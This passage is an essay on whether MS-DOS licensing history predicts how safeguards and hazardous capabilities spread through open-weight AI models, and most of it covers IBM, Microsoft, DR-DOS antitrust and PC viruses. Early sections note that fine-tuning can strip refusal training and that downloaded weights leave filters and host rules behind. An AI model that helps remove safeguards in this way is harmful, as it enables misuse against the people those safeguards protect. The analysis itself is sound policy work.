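# MS-DOS licensing as a guide to how safety measures spread through open-weight AI models

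## What is being compared, and what would the comparison predict?

In the 1980s most manufacturers of personal computers built their machines around MS-DOS, an operating system owned by Microsoft. Many companies now build AI products around models they did not train, because the developers publish them for anyone to download. The comparison suggests that if one downloadable model became the common base of an industry, as MS-DOS did, its dangerous abilities and its safety measures might both reach everything others built from it. The question is how far the history of MS-DOS supports that forecast.

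### MS-DOS and open-weight models

An operating system is the program that manages a computer's hardware and runs its other programs. IBM licensed one for the personal computer it launched in 1981 from Microsoft, then a small company, which had acquired the program from another firm. The former Microsoft manager Joel Spolsky, in a 2002 account that Gwern quotes at length in *Laws of Tech*, stresses that Microsoft took care not to sell IBM an exclusive licence. When Compaq and hundreds of other firms legally copied the IBM PC from IBM's own documentation, Microsoft could license the same system, MS-DOS, to all of them. These original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), which here means companies that build PCs and install a licensed operating system, competed until the PC was a commodity with falling prices and thin margins. Cheaper PCs raised demand for the operating system, the one part they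 all needed. MS-DOS dominated the market for IBM-compatible PCs until about 1995. It was a de facto standard, a product that everyone builds on because others do, rather than one chosen by a standards body.

An AI language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these numbers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese AI, defines open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify. Developers usually keep the training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can therefore modify the finished weights but cannot repeat the training that produced them, as a Lawfare essay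 on Meta's Llama 3.2 explains.

A release becomes a product in a few steps. The developer posts a base model, which others will adapt, on a public site such as Hugging Face. Another company may then make a derivative by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or by compressing it, which means storing each number less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how releases in 2025 increasingly came prepared for this stage, in compressed formats and matched to the software that serves a model to its users. Finally, someone runs the model, either on their own machines or through a host, a company that runs models on its servers and sells access. The choice often depends on the model's size. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, the Chinese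 model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is impractical to run locally, while IBM designs its Granite models, which have 30 billion or fewer, largely to run on companies' own premises.

The comparison is already a little strained, because an OEM received a finished program that it had little practical means of rewriting, whereas anyone who downloads weights can change them. The source of revenue also differs. Spolsky's argument is about complements, which are products that people buy together. Microsoft sold the operating system, so it wanted the PC to be cheap. RedMonk describes open weights as "a tactic, not a business model", and gives the example of NVIDIA, which can afford to give away its Nemotron models because it wants to sell more chips. In Spolsky's terms, Nemotron is the cheap complement, as the PC was, and the chips are what the company makes money from, as MS-DOS was for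 Microsoft.

### What travels with a copy

"Safety-relevant capabilities" covers both hazardous capabilities and safeguards, which spread in different ways. A hazardous capability is one that could do serious harm if someone misused it, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from causing harm.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets its hazardous capabilities. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting. The same capabilities also have legitimate uses, which makes harm harder to tally. RedMonk recounts that Hugging Face, while under attack, asked leading closed models for help, was refused,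 and defended itself with an unrestricted GLM model instead.

Safeguards can sit in three places. A developer can build one into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. An operator can run a separate program that filters requests or answers. A host can impose rules on its customers, watch for breaches and close accounts.

Suppose a retailer downloads an open-weight model to build a customer-service bot. It fine-tunes the model on old customer conversations and adds a filter that blocks abuse and any request unrelated to an order. It runs the bot on servers rented from a cloud company whose terms forbid writing malware. Then an employee copies the model file to a laptop at home. If the original model could write working attack code, the copy very probably can too, although the retailer never wanted that ability and may not know it is there. The copy also keeps the developer's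 refusal training, though fine-tuning may have weakened it. The filter stays on the retailer's server because it is a separate program, and the model runs without it. The cloud company's terms don't apply to the copy on the laptop, and the company can't see what anyone does with it.

Much of this had already happened once, when the retailer downloaded its own copy. *Media Monitor* notes that Anthropic screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or weapons work and can shut down accounts. A downloaded model has no such filter, and nobody can revoke access to it. A developer may publish a filter alongside the weights, but each downloader has to choose to install it. Even refusal training is less secure than the ability it restricts, because anyone with the weights can train it away. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight AI, names fine-tuning as one way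 around built-in safeguards. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 US government report, warns that direct access to weights lets people remove content filters and blocklists.

Most people cannot run a model the size of Kimi K3 at home even if they have the file, so the host matters more than the laptop story suggests. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that ordinary users get their weights from a platform like Hugging Face or use servers at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. The balance between the three places may also shift. In O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly reports an observation that each new leading model has more of its behaviour, including its guardrails, fixed in the weights and less in layers that outsiders can edit. His complaint is about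 closed models, but if developers of open-weight models did the same, more of their safeguards would at least be present when the weights are first copied.

### The precedents people use

Writers on open models often draw on history, but seldom to answer questions about safety. *The war between competing AI models* (Ma, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports on a note by Deutsche Bank analyst Adrian Cox that offers several parallels. One is the contest between direct and alternating current in the 1880s. Another is VHS's victory over Betamax, which people thought technically superior. VHS won because its owner, JVC, licensed it broadly and an ecosystem grew around it. By this analogy, open models need only be good enough, cheap and widely available. That closely resembles the MS-DOS story, but Cox does not expect it to repeat. He thinks the outcome is more likely to resemble the smartphone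 market, where Apple's controlled system coexists with Google's larger and more customisable Android.

The other popular comparison is with open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. Ma also reports that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a letter in July 2026 that cited the growth of open source in the 1980s as a shared foundation for American engineers. O'Reilly prefers the example of the 1990s, when the open-source web server Apache outlasted rival products from Netscape and Microsoft, and he puts Linux, the open-source operating system, in the same tradition. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, cites the browser wars. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, is less optimistic about this history, arguing that open source set out to free computer users and ended up freeing developers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in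 the *Wisconsin Law Review*, want to move beyond the software analogy and consider the openness of each component of an AI system separately. Their approach suits the problem of safeguards well because a filter and a set of weights can be distributed separately.

Writers do invoke the PC era, but in arguments about closed models and about who will make the money. In an October 2025 Stratechery essay, Ben Thompson uses the history of IBM and DOS to argue that OpenAI is trying to become "the Windows of AI". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had used the same history in an April 2022 email, writing that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. The email became evidence in a lawsuit in 2026, and GeekWire reported it from the trial. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM* explains the worry: IBM had built the PC, let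 someone else supply the operating system, and lost the platform. O'Reilly's *An Architecture of Participation for AI* (2025) treats Microsoft as the monopolist of the PC age and warns against naming AI's monopolist too early.

Nobody seems to have used MS-DOS to argue about open-weight models or about the spread of safeguards. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction that combines the MS-DOS record with claims people make about open models on other grounds.

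One historical case can suggest a mechanism but not a probability. Estimating how often widely licensed products become lasting standards would require a list that included the failures, and MS-DOS comes to mind because it succeeded. Even Cox's short list contains both a winner that drove out its rival and a pair that share the market. MS-DOS offers a chain of causes, running from a non-exclusive licence through cheap machines to an installed base that nobody could practically leave, and the comparison depends on whether each link has a counterpart among open-weight models. If a link is missing, the forecast may still come true for some other reason, but MS-DOS is no longer evidence for it.

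### Three predictions

The dominance prediction is that one supplier's base will become the standard and remain so. In the PC market, applications were much of the reason this happened. According to Stratechery, DOS and the programs written for it were established before Apple's Macintosh appeared in 1984, so Microsoft could spend a decade catching up on ease of use without losing its position. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) make a similar prediction for AI, that the models developers build on will become the infrastructure of the world's AI systems. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in the field. The opposite view is at least as plausible. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, bturtel observes that moving from Windows to Linux meant rewriting nearly everything, while changing language models often means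 changing one parameter in the code, because they all take ordinary language as input.

That seems right for a company that only sends prompts to a model. It is less true of one that has fine-tuned a model, because the adjustments fit one set of weights and the company would have to repeat the work on another. Popularity in a given month is therefore weak evidence either way. Evidence for dominance would be a single model family that underlies most derivatives through several generations, with developers continuing to use it when something better comes out. The prediction fails if the lead changes with each strong release, or if developers remain divided among several families for years.

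The inheritance prediction is that whatever the supplier builds into the base reaches everything built on it. This does not require one dominant base model, since five rivals could each pass on their own traits. Researchers could test the prediction by putting a base model and its derivatives through the same trials and scoring dangerous abilities and refusals separately. Similar scores on both would support the prediction, and large, erratic differences on both would refute it. If derivatives kept the abilities but lost the refusals, the analogy would hold for dangerous abilities but not for safety measures. The MS-DOS case gives no reason to expect this split, because an OEM that installed the program took its useful features and its weaknesses together.

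The control prediction is that the supplier can set terms for those who build on its base, and can change them later. Hrant Kostanyan, who works on governance at the open-model company Reflection, comes close to making this prediction in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), where he connects who controls the base others build on with how AI's risks are tested and controlled. Most writers on the subject doubt that the developer keeps such control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, holds that developers lose it once they publish the weights, and *Beyond the Binary* adds that nobody can recall a released model. The prediction would gain support if downstream companies changed their products because a developer's licence required it, or if a corrected version actually displaced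 the faulty one. Old copies that stay in wide use on terms nobody enforces would count against it. A cloud company's refusal to host a dangerous model would also count against it, even though it might do a great deal for safety, because the power belongs to the host and not to the supplier.

MS-DOS is a fairer comparison for open-weight models than modern Windows, which Microsoft can repair over the internet. Microsoft could not update MS-DOS on a machine that a PC maker had already sold, and a user who wanted a newer version had to reinstall the system. Whatever control Microsoft had over the PC makers came from its contracts with them and their need for the next version.

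## How did Microsoft come to control the standard for PC clones?

The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on November 6th* dates Microsoft's contract with IBM to 6 November 1980. That contract led to Microsoft's contracts with other PC makers, because it left Microsoft free to license the same operating system to IBM's competitors. Microsoft gained control over those companies only later, first through the software that other companies wrote for MS-DOS and then through the terms on which it sold MS-DOS.

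### The IBM contract and the purchase of 86-DOS

IBM wanted a personal computer ready within a year, which was too little time to design one in its usual way. Bill Lowe, who first led the project, recalls in PBS's *The Television Program Transcripts* that his plan relied on technology and software from outside the company. The leading operating system was Digital Research's CP/M, but IBM and Digital Research could not agree on a licence. IBM turned instead to Microsoft, which mainly sold programming languages and had no suitable operating system of its own.

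Tim Paterson of Seattle Computer Products, a small Seattle firm, had written an operating system, later called 86-DOS, by going through the CP/M manual and reproducing each function that CP/M offered to programs. *The IBM PC, Part 3* (Maher, 2012) recounts that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, asked Jack Sams of IBM which of their companies should acquire it. Sams left it to Microsoft because, he later said, "We wanted this to be their problem."

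Microsoft acquired 86-DOS in two steps. In January 1981 it bought a licence to distribute the system to manufacturers. It paid Seattle Computer Products $10,000 upfront and owed another $10,000 for each manufacturer it signed, or $15,000 if the manufacturer also received the source code. On 27 July, about two weeks before IBM announced the PC, Microsoft bought the system outright for a further $50,000. It renamed the system MS-DOS and licensed it to more than seventy companies within a year. Those licences would have cost it at least $700,000 under the January terms, but as owner it owed Seattle Computer Products nothing for them and could set its own conditions.

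Accounts differ on what IBM paid. Gates told PBS that Microsoft got a fixed fee of about $80,000, some extra money for special work, and no royalty. Maher describes a royalty on each copy and a payment of $700,000 on signing. Caldera was suing Microsoft, yet its court brief, the *Consolidated Statement of Facts*, supports Gates's version by calling IBM's licence royalty-free. If that is right, Microsoft stood to gain little from the PC's success unless other manufacturers copied the machine and needed an operating system for it. Gates called that prospect the deal's "primary upside".

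### Did Microsoft outwit IBM?

In the popular version of the story, IBM failed to see what it was giving away. PBS's narrator claims that IBM never imagined Microsoft would sell the system to anyone else. Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, calls the PC venture the worst mistake in business history because it handed so much of IBM's value to Microsoft and to Intel, which made the processor.

According to the people who made the deal, IBM had practical reasons to license the operating system rather than buy it. Lowe had persuaded IBM's chairman to rely on outside software, and Sams wanted another company to be responsible for it. Buying the system would have cost more and left a small team with an uncertain future to maintain it. Gates says he expected copies of the PC because other firms had already built machines compatible with IBM's mainframes, and IBM knew that history at least as well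 as he did. IBM also had some protection against copying, because it held the copyright on one essential chip.

IBM accepted similar terms again in 1985, when clones had been on sale for more than two years. The two companies agreed to develop software together, and Gates said that Microsoft would license the results to others on a non-exclusive basis, according to *IBM and Microsoft Will Develop Jointly Certain Software for Desktop Computers*. This is weak evidence about 1980, since by 1985 IBM may have lacked the leverage to get better terms. Still, the most likely explanation is that IBM knowingly accepted a non-exclusive licence in 1980 and badly underestimated what the right to license others would be worth.

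### From MS-DOS machines to IBM clones

The chip IBM counted on held the BIOS, the basic code that connects a PC's hardware to its software. Other firms could buy the processor from Intel and the other parts from many suppliers, but copying the BIOS would have infringed IBM's copyright. Compaq got around this by having one engineer study the chip and write an exact specification of what it did. Programmers who had never seen IBM's code then wrote new code to match. The job took fifteen senior programmers several months and cost $1 million. Compaq showed its computer in November 1982 and sold 47,000 in the first year.

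At that point a computer could run MS-DOS without being a copy of the IBM PC. Microsoft had designed the system for any machine with a processor from Intel's 8086 family. Microsoft gave each manufacturer a standard core and a development kit, and the manufacturer wrote the parts that operated its own screen, keyboard and disks. Many manufacturers sold their versions under their own names, such as Zenith's Z-DOS for the Z-100, COMPAQ-DOS and NCR-DOS.

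A program that did everything through MS-DOS could in principle run on all these machines, but many programmers found that too slow, especially for games, and wrote code that controlled the IBM PC's hardware directly. Those programs could fail on the Z-100 or the Tandy 2000, even though both ran MS-DOS. Compaq, unlike Zenith with the Z-100, could promise customers that the popular IBM software would work on its machine. Manufacturers soon gave up their own designs and copied IBM's, helped by suppliers who sold ready-made, legally written BIOS chips. One version of MS-DOS could then serve almost the whole market.

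So a common stock of software required a common hardware design as well as a common operating system. The hardware design was IBM's, but IBM could not charge the clone makers for copying it legally, whereas Microsoft could charge them for MS-DOS.

Microsoft charged little at first. Woroch, Warren-Boulton and Baseman (1998), in *Exclusionary Behavior in the Market for Operating System Software*, report that it initially offered manufacturers unlimited copies of MS-DOS for $95,000, and for a time charged half that. Under a flat fee, a supplier earns nothing extra when a customer sells more computers. Around 1983 Microsoft began to base its fees on how many computers each manufacturer sold. It negotiated every contract separately and never published a price list.

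### Why users, programmers and PC makers stayed

The US Department of Justice's *Complaint* against Microsoft, filed in July 1994, explains why competitors found MS-DOS so hard to displace. Buyers want an operating system that runs plenty of good programs. They also want one that many other people use, so they can share information and work on other machines without retraining. Software companies prefer to write for the system with the most users, and PC makers are reluctant to promote one with few users and few programs. A new system therefore has to win over three groups, each of which has reason to wait for the others. Economists call the underlying phenomenon a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it.

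In May 1981, three months before the IBM PC went on sale, Gates was already arguing at an industry conference that the need for standards leads "in an individual product category, to a natural monopoly" (Taylor, *What To Do With The Microsoft Monster*).

By June 1993 about 120 million PCs used MS-DOS, a figure the department took from Microsoft's annual report. The complaint alleges that there were at least 50,000 applications for MS-DOS and that Microsoft's market share had been above 70% for almost a decade. No trial tested these allegations, because the case ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. Both sides would probably have agreed that MS-DOS was dominant, though. Caldera cites testimony from Microsoft's own economic expert that MS-DOS was the standard by 1985. The two sides disagreed more about whether Microsoft had used illegal contracts to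 stay dominant.

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement*, which explains the settlement, gives each operating system's share of sales to PC makers in 1993. MS-DOS had 79% and IBM's PC-DOS had 13%. OS/2, a newer IBM system, had 4%, DR-DOS had 3% and Unix had 1%. PC-DOS began as the same program as MS-DOS, so about 92% of the copies sold descended from Paterson's system.

OS/2 won only a small share of the market, even though IBM had a famous name and spent more than $2 billion on the system, according to an estimate cited by Woroch and colleagues. The network effect may not fully explain the failure. IBM had begun OS/2 as a joint project with Microsoft, and Jim Cannavino, who took over IBM's PC division in 1989, told PBS that he and Gates soon agreed the project would not succeed the way they were managing it.

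Anne Bingaman, the Department of Justice's antitrust chief, noted in the department's *Microsoft Agrees to End Unfair Monopolistic Practices* (1994) that Microsoft had maintained its operating-system prices while the prices of other components fell dramatically. This is roughly what we would expect from Spolsky's argument about complements. PC makers therefore had a good reason to look for a cheaper supplier.

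### DR-DOS and the per-processor licence

Digital Research made CP/M, the operating system Tim Paterson had imitated when he wrote what became MS-DOS. In 1988 it released DR-DOS, which ran programs written for MS-DOS. Several PC makers, unhappy with Microsoft's control of the market, had urged Digital Research to build it. The network effect did not stop manufacturers from switching to DR-DOS, because they could keep the applications their customers wanted.

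In an August 1989 message quoted in Caldera's brief, Gates guessed that he could have charged 30–40% more for DOS if nobody had cloned it. MS-DOS was also technically weak. IBM had developed version 4.0 on its own while Microsoft concentrated on OS/2, and Gates conceded that it had "a terrible reputation". DR-DOS 5.0 came out in spring 1990 to excellent reviews. By the end of the year, according to Woroch and colleagues, DR-DOS had 10% of new shipments, against 70% for MS-DOS and 18% for IBM.

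Microsoft already had a contract that made switching to a rival operating system expensive. Under a per-processor licence, which Microsoft began using in 1988, a PC maker paid Microsoft for every machine that contained a given type of processor, whichever operating system the maker installed. Suppose a PC maker sells 100,000 machines a year and MS-DOS costs $20 a copy. A rival system costs $10, and the maker would like to put it on 30,000 of the machines.

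| Arrangement (invented figures) | Paid to Microsoft | Paid to the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-DOS on every PC | $2,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Mixed, with per-copy fees | $1,400,000 | $300,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Mixed, with per-processor fees | $2,000,000 | $300,000 | $2,300,000 |

With per-copy fees, the manufacturer saves $300,000 by using the cheaper system on some machines, but with per-processor fees, it pays $300,000 more than if it had used MS-DOS on all of them. It would then have reason to switch only if buyers valued the rival system at least $10 more than MS-DOS. Even if the rival cut its price to zero, the manufacturer would save nothing by switching.

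Manufacturers signed because Microsoft, as Woroch and colleagues report, charged significantly more for MS-DOS without the per-processor term. If the per-copy price in the example were $30 instead of $20, the mixed arrangement would cost $2.4 million, more than paying twice under the per-processor licence. Each manufacturer could therefore be right to sign even if all of them would have preferred a market with two viable suppliers.

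One economic defence of such contracts is that an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so it can be efficient for the buyer to pay a lump sum and nothing for each additional copy. Woroch and colleagues reply that Microsoft's fee was not a true lump sum. Microsoft calculated it from the manufacturer's expected sales, so a company that sold more PCs one year could expect a larger bill the next.

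Techrights' *Amstrad MS License Agreement* reproduces parts of Microsoft's July 1990 licence agreement with the British PC maker Amstrad. Amstrad owed $5.50 to $16, depending on the computer, for each covered computer it shipped or each copy it distributed, whichever number was greater. It also had to pay at least $500,000 in the first period and $750,000 in the second. At those rates, the first minimum covered about 31,000 to 91,000 computers. If Amstrad sold fewer, it could credit the difference towards later royalties while the agreement lasted, but it could not get any of the money back except the payment it made on signing.

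Contracts like these could be hard to leave. The typical per-processor licence ran for two years, according to Woroch and colleagues, while the Department of Justice alleged that Microsoft's licences often ran for three years or more. A manufacturer that had overestimated its sales could lose a large prepaid balance if it didn't renew.

The licences covered 20% of the MS-DOS copies that PC makers bought in fiscal 1989, 27% in fiscal 1991, 50% in 1992 and 60% in 1993. Microsoft already had more than 70% of the market before it introduced them, so they cannot explain how it came to dominate, though they may explain how it stayed dominant when a compatible competitor appeared.

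DR-DOS shipments fell from 1.82 million copies in 1991 to 1.62 million in 1992, while those of MS-DOS rose from 13.2 million to 18.5 million. Microsoft's staff partly credited the contracts. "Another DRI [Digital Research] prospect bites the dust with a per processor DOS agreement," one employee wrote in a report from October 1990. The quotation comes from Caldera, whose lawyers picked the most damaging messages that Microsoft's employees had written.

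DR-DOS faced other pressures besides the contracts. Microsoft announced MS-DOS 5.0 within a month of DR-DOS 5.0 and shipped it more than a year later, which encouraged customers to wait. Microsoft also had Windows, which then ran on top of MS-DOS or a close substitute and which PC buyers increasingly expected. About 2.4 million copies of MS-DOS shipped with Windows in 1991, and 11.1 million in 1992. One Microsoft manager described offering a customer Windows for $15 in a package with DOS, or $35 without it. A test version of Windows 3.1 displayed an error message when it detected a competing DOS, although the two worked together. Because these pressures overlapped, the figures can't show how many sales DR-DOS lost to per-processor licences.

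### A settlement instead of a trial

The US Federal Trade Commission investigated first. It voted twice on whether to seek an order against Microsoft's practices and tied 2–2 both times. The Department of Justice then took over the case and filed its complaint and the proposed settlement together on 15 July 1994. The department said a trial would be costly and unnecessary because the settlement provided all the relief the department sought. A district judge rejected the settlement as inadequate, but an appeals court upheld it.

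The decree banned per-processor licences and minimum commitments and limited new licences to one year, with an option to renew for another. Microsoft could still charge for every computer of a particular model. A manufacturer that wanted to sell some of its PCs with another operating system could avoid the fee on those PCs by giving them a new model name.

The economist Nicholas Economides points out that the decree left Microsoft free to offer quantity discounts. Woroch and colleagues think this undermined the whole remedy, because a discount can have much the same effect as a per-processor fee. If the price falls steeply just as an order reaches the number of PCs a manufacturer expects to sell, a manufacturer that buys a few thousand copies elsewhere loses the discount on all the copies it buys from Microsoft. They report that Microsoft adopted discount schedules like this in South Korea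 after regulators there banned per-processor licences in 1992. The Department of Justice, however, wrote that it had no evidence of Microsoft using discounts to exclude competitors, and it promised to investigate if that changed.

The decree came too late for anyone to learn whether DR-DOS could have recovered under fairer contracts. Novell, which had bought Digital Research in 1991, withdrew DR-DOS in autumn 1994. The following year Microsoft released Windows 95, which included its own version of DOS.

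### Where Microsoft's control came from

The 1980 contract left Microsoft free to license MS-DOS to anyone, but it did little to bind the clone makers. Microsoft gained most of its control through what it did afterwards.

Microsoft bought 86-DOS in 1981, which allowed it to keep the code closed. It could give PC makers a finished core and let them write only the parts around it. It also left some of the connections between its systems and other companies' applications undocumented. Woroch and colleagues note that Microsoft could change these connections in a later version and break programs that relied on them.

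Microsoft began charging royalties tied to sales around 1983, once there were clone makers to pay them. It introduced more restrictive terms later, starting with per-processor licences in 1988. In 1994 it tried to extend its restrictions from PC makers to programmers by asking leading software companies that were testing the next version of Windows to sign unusually strict confidentiality agreements. The Department of Justice alleged that these agreements would have kept the companies' developers from working with competing systems for an unreasonably long time.

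Microsoft could sell new versions of MS-DOS to manufacturers that already had it, and its contracts could make those versions more profitable. According to the Techrights extracts, Amstrad could decline a new version, but if it accepted a later one, it owed the fees for those it had skipped. This term gave Microsoft influence only when customers wanted the new version. That demand was far from certain after the poor reception of 4.0, and Amstrad's 1990 licence also covered the older 3.3.

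The applications were the most durable tie, and Microsoft needed no contract to create it. Other companies had written most of them because customers used MS-DOS, and no consent decree could change that. But the applications tied users to any system that could run them, including DR-DOS, so Microsoft had to rely on its contracts, new versions of MS-DOS and eventually Windows to keep those users.

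## How did security protections spread through PCs and Android phones?

PC makers licensed MS-DOS for its applications and got its weaknesses too. Microsoft later gave Windows much better protection, and Google did the same for Android, its phone operating system. In all three cases, one supplier's software ran on machines that many other companies built. Contrary to the inheritance prediction, protections in the shared software often didn't reach all of those machines, because users had to switch them on, keep them updated or buy new hardware to get them.

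### Why one virus could run on every clone

Memory protection stops a running program from touching memory that belongs to another program or to the operating system. The processor in the original IBM PC lacked this feature. Intel added it to a chip in 1982 and improved it in 1985, but MS-DOS kept running in the older mode because the applications that made it valuable relied on direct access to memory and hardware. MS-DOS also had no user accounts or permissions. A user could mark a file as read-only, but any program could remove the mark. These were reasonable choices for a machine with one user and no network. The first version had 4,000 lines of code and ran in 8 kilobytes of memory, according to Virus Bulletin (1993), a trade journal on computer viruses.

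A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs or onto disks, and MS-DOS did almost nothing to stop one. Researchers first saw Jerusalem, a file virus, in December 1987. When someone ran an infected program, Jerusalem stayed in memory as an extension of MS-DOS and copied itself into the programs the user ran afterwards. A boot virus instead occupied the part of a disk that a PC reads first when it starts, so it was running before MS-DOS loaded.

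File viruses used the functions that MS-DOS offered to every program, and boot viruses used the BIOS. Clones reproduced both closely enough to run the popular applications, so they would run the viruses too. By January 1995 there were about 5,600 known viruses for the PC and about 45 for the Macintosh, which had its own operating system.

*Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes how small changes in hardware could wipe out a virus, even one that could run on any PC. Brain, one of the first PC viruses, infected only diskettes, so it faded once PCs had hard disks and people stopped starting their machines from a diskette. Stoned, for a time the most common virus in the world, could copy itself only to a diskette in the PC's first drive. It had begun on 5.25-inch diskettes, and it declined as manufacturers made the 3.5-inch drive the first one.

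White and his colleagues at IBM explain these histories with a simple model from the study of disease. Each day, an infected PC has some chance of infecting another, and its owner has some chance of finding and removing the virus. The virus can slowly become common and then level off if infection is more likely than removal, but it dies out if removal is more likely. A protection can therefore succeed without catching every infection, as long as enough people remove viruses faster than they pass them on.

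### What the virus surveys measured

In 1991 the market research firm Dataquest surveyed North American organisations that together had about 618,000 PCs. It found that 63% of the organisations had had at least one virus incident, which *The New York Times* misreported as 63% of 600,000 PC users having experienced a virus. Kephart and White estimate in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* that press reports of this kind made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was.

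A survey of large companies will find viruses at nearly every company even if almost every PC is clean. If each PC has a probability p of bringing in a virus during a year, an organisation with N PCs has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^N of at least one incident. Kephart and White convert Dataquest's 1990 result into 0.42 incidents per 1,000 PCs. At that rate, the chance of an incident was 4.1% for an organisation with 100 PCs, 34.3% for one with 1,000, and 98.5% for one with 10,000.

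Dataquest also asked how many viruses an organisation had found "on any PCs or diskettes", and some respondents seem to have counted infected machines instead of separate outbreaks. Others had to remember events from almost two years earlier.

IBM had better data for a narrower population. It recorded incidents as they happened among several hundred thousand business PCs, whose users had anti-virus software and a central team to call. In the last quarter of 1991, about one PC in 1,000 caught a virus from outside. White and colleagues reported roughly the same rate in 1995. They found that fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses had ever appeared in a real incident, and that ten viruses caused more than two thirds of the incidents in the latest year. Homes and universities, which mostly lacked a central team to call, may well have done worse.

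Virus Bulletin's *The Real Virus Problem* (1993) reports another survey, from December of that year. Of 521 respondents, 280 had never had a virus incident, and 166 had had one within the past year. Of the 241 who had ever had one, 63 did not know the type of virus. Like Dataquest's figures, these count respondents, not machines.

The IBM researchers also found that a company's own precautions made incidents smaller. When the organisations they studied were first introducing anti-virus measures, an average incident involved 3.4 PCs. By 1991 the average was 1.6, and the share of incidents that reached more than five PCs had fallen from 12% to 2.5%. The measures were ordinary: installing the software, teaching people what a virus is and whom to tell, and cleaning up quickly. Customers took all of these steps without needing Microsoft or the PC maker to do anything.

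### The anti-virus program in MS-DOS 6

Microsoft added its own protection in March 1993, when it released MS-DOS 6 with a program called Microsoft Anti-Virus. A smaller company, Central Point Software, had supplied the program, a lightly altered version of its own product. It mainly searched disks for code from known viruses, but it could also check whether files had changed. Virus Bulletin's reviewer, Keith Jackson, had little doubt that it would become extremely widespread. He expected trouble for rival anti-virus companies, since few users would pay for something that came free with the operating system.

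MS-DOS looks like a good test of whether market share can spread a safeguard, because it dominated sales to PC makers and included the security program.

Virus Bulletin's editor cautiously supported the program. He argued that debates about best practice were irrelevant to most people, who knew nothing about viruses and never made a backup, and that "some protection is better than none." He expected the program to stop Form, a common boot virus, and thought it might gradually reduce the number of common viruses in circulation. But he warned companies not to rely on it, because virus writers would all own a copy and could test their work against it before releasing anything.

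In Jackson's tests, Microsoft's version missed ten viruses. Central Point's own version, tested four months earlier, had missed four of 215. The check for altered files seemed to look only at a file's date, time and size, so a virus that left these unchanged could escape it. Microsoft's version also still had a bug that Jackson had reported in the original.

A scanner's list also goes out of date, and Microsoft had no good way to update it. Customers in the United States could buy an upgrade for $14.95 or use a modem to download new virus patterns from a Microsoft bulletin board. Those who did neither kept the original list. Updating was laborious even for companies with technical staff. The same issue of Virus Bulletin points out that to install a monthly update, a support manager would have to visit 50 machines every working day for every thousand he managed.

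Virus Bulletin (1995) later compared 24 scanners, including those that came with Microsoft's, IBM's and Novell's versions of DOS. IBM also sold a newer scanner separately. The overall score is the average of four tests, and the table shows two of them.

| Scanner | Newest file | Viruses in circulation (of 126) | Boot viruses (of 11) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, with MS-DOS | May 1994 | 77 | 2 | 45.1 |
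| Novell, with Novell DOS 7 | January 1994 | 106 | 7 | 63.8 |
| IBM, with PC-DOS 6.3 | January 1994 | 106 | 7 | 64.0 |
| IBM, sold separately | August 1994 | 119 | 11 | 87.3 |
| Dr Solomon's, sold separately | September 1994 | 126 | 11 | 99.9 |

The two IBM rows are the most useful comparison because the same company made both programs. IBM's bundled scanner was about six months older than its other one and missed four boot viruses that the newer one found. Age explains Microsoft's result less well. Its program came last of the 24, even though several others, including both rival bundled scanners, had older files.

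The weakness of Microsoft's scanner on boot viruses mattered because, according to White and colleagues, boot viruses caused nearly 90% of incidents by the second quarter of 1995. The scanner found only two of the eleven boot viruses in Virus Bulletin's test. At least four of the eleven (Form, AntiEXE, Parity Boot and Monkey) belonged to families on IBM's list of the ten most common viruses, so the scanner must have missed at least two of those four.

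Form, the virus that the editor had expected MS-DOS 6 to stop, rose steadily through 1992 and 1993, became the most common virus in the world and levelled off by the end of 1994. Any effect the bundled scanner had on Form's worldwide spread is hard to find in IBM's figures. That doesn't prove the scanner was useless, because many people kept an older version of MS-DOS, the scanner was optional during setup, and Form might have risen further without it.

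White and colleagues reach the same conclusion about anti-virus software in general, although their employer, IBM, sold it. They reason that if scanners had caused the changes in how common different viruses were, all the well-known viruses should have declined together. Instead, some became more common while others nearly vanished. They say that even older programs could detect all the common viruses, but this seems to overstate what Microsoft's program could detect.

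A scare in 1992 had already shown that a rush to install antivirus software could help only briefly. The Michelangelo virus was due to erase disks on 6 March, and television networks predicted a disaster. People queued around the block to buy scanners and found many viruses, mostly not Michelangelo. Reported incidents dropped for a few months, then rose again.

### How Windows suppressed file viruses by accident

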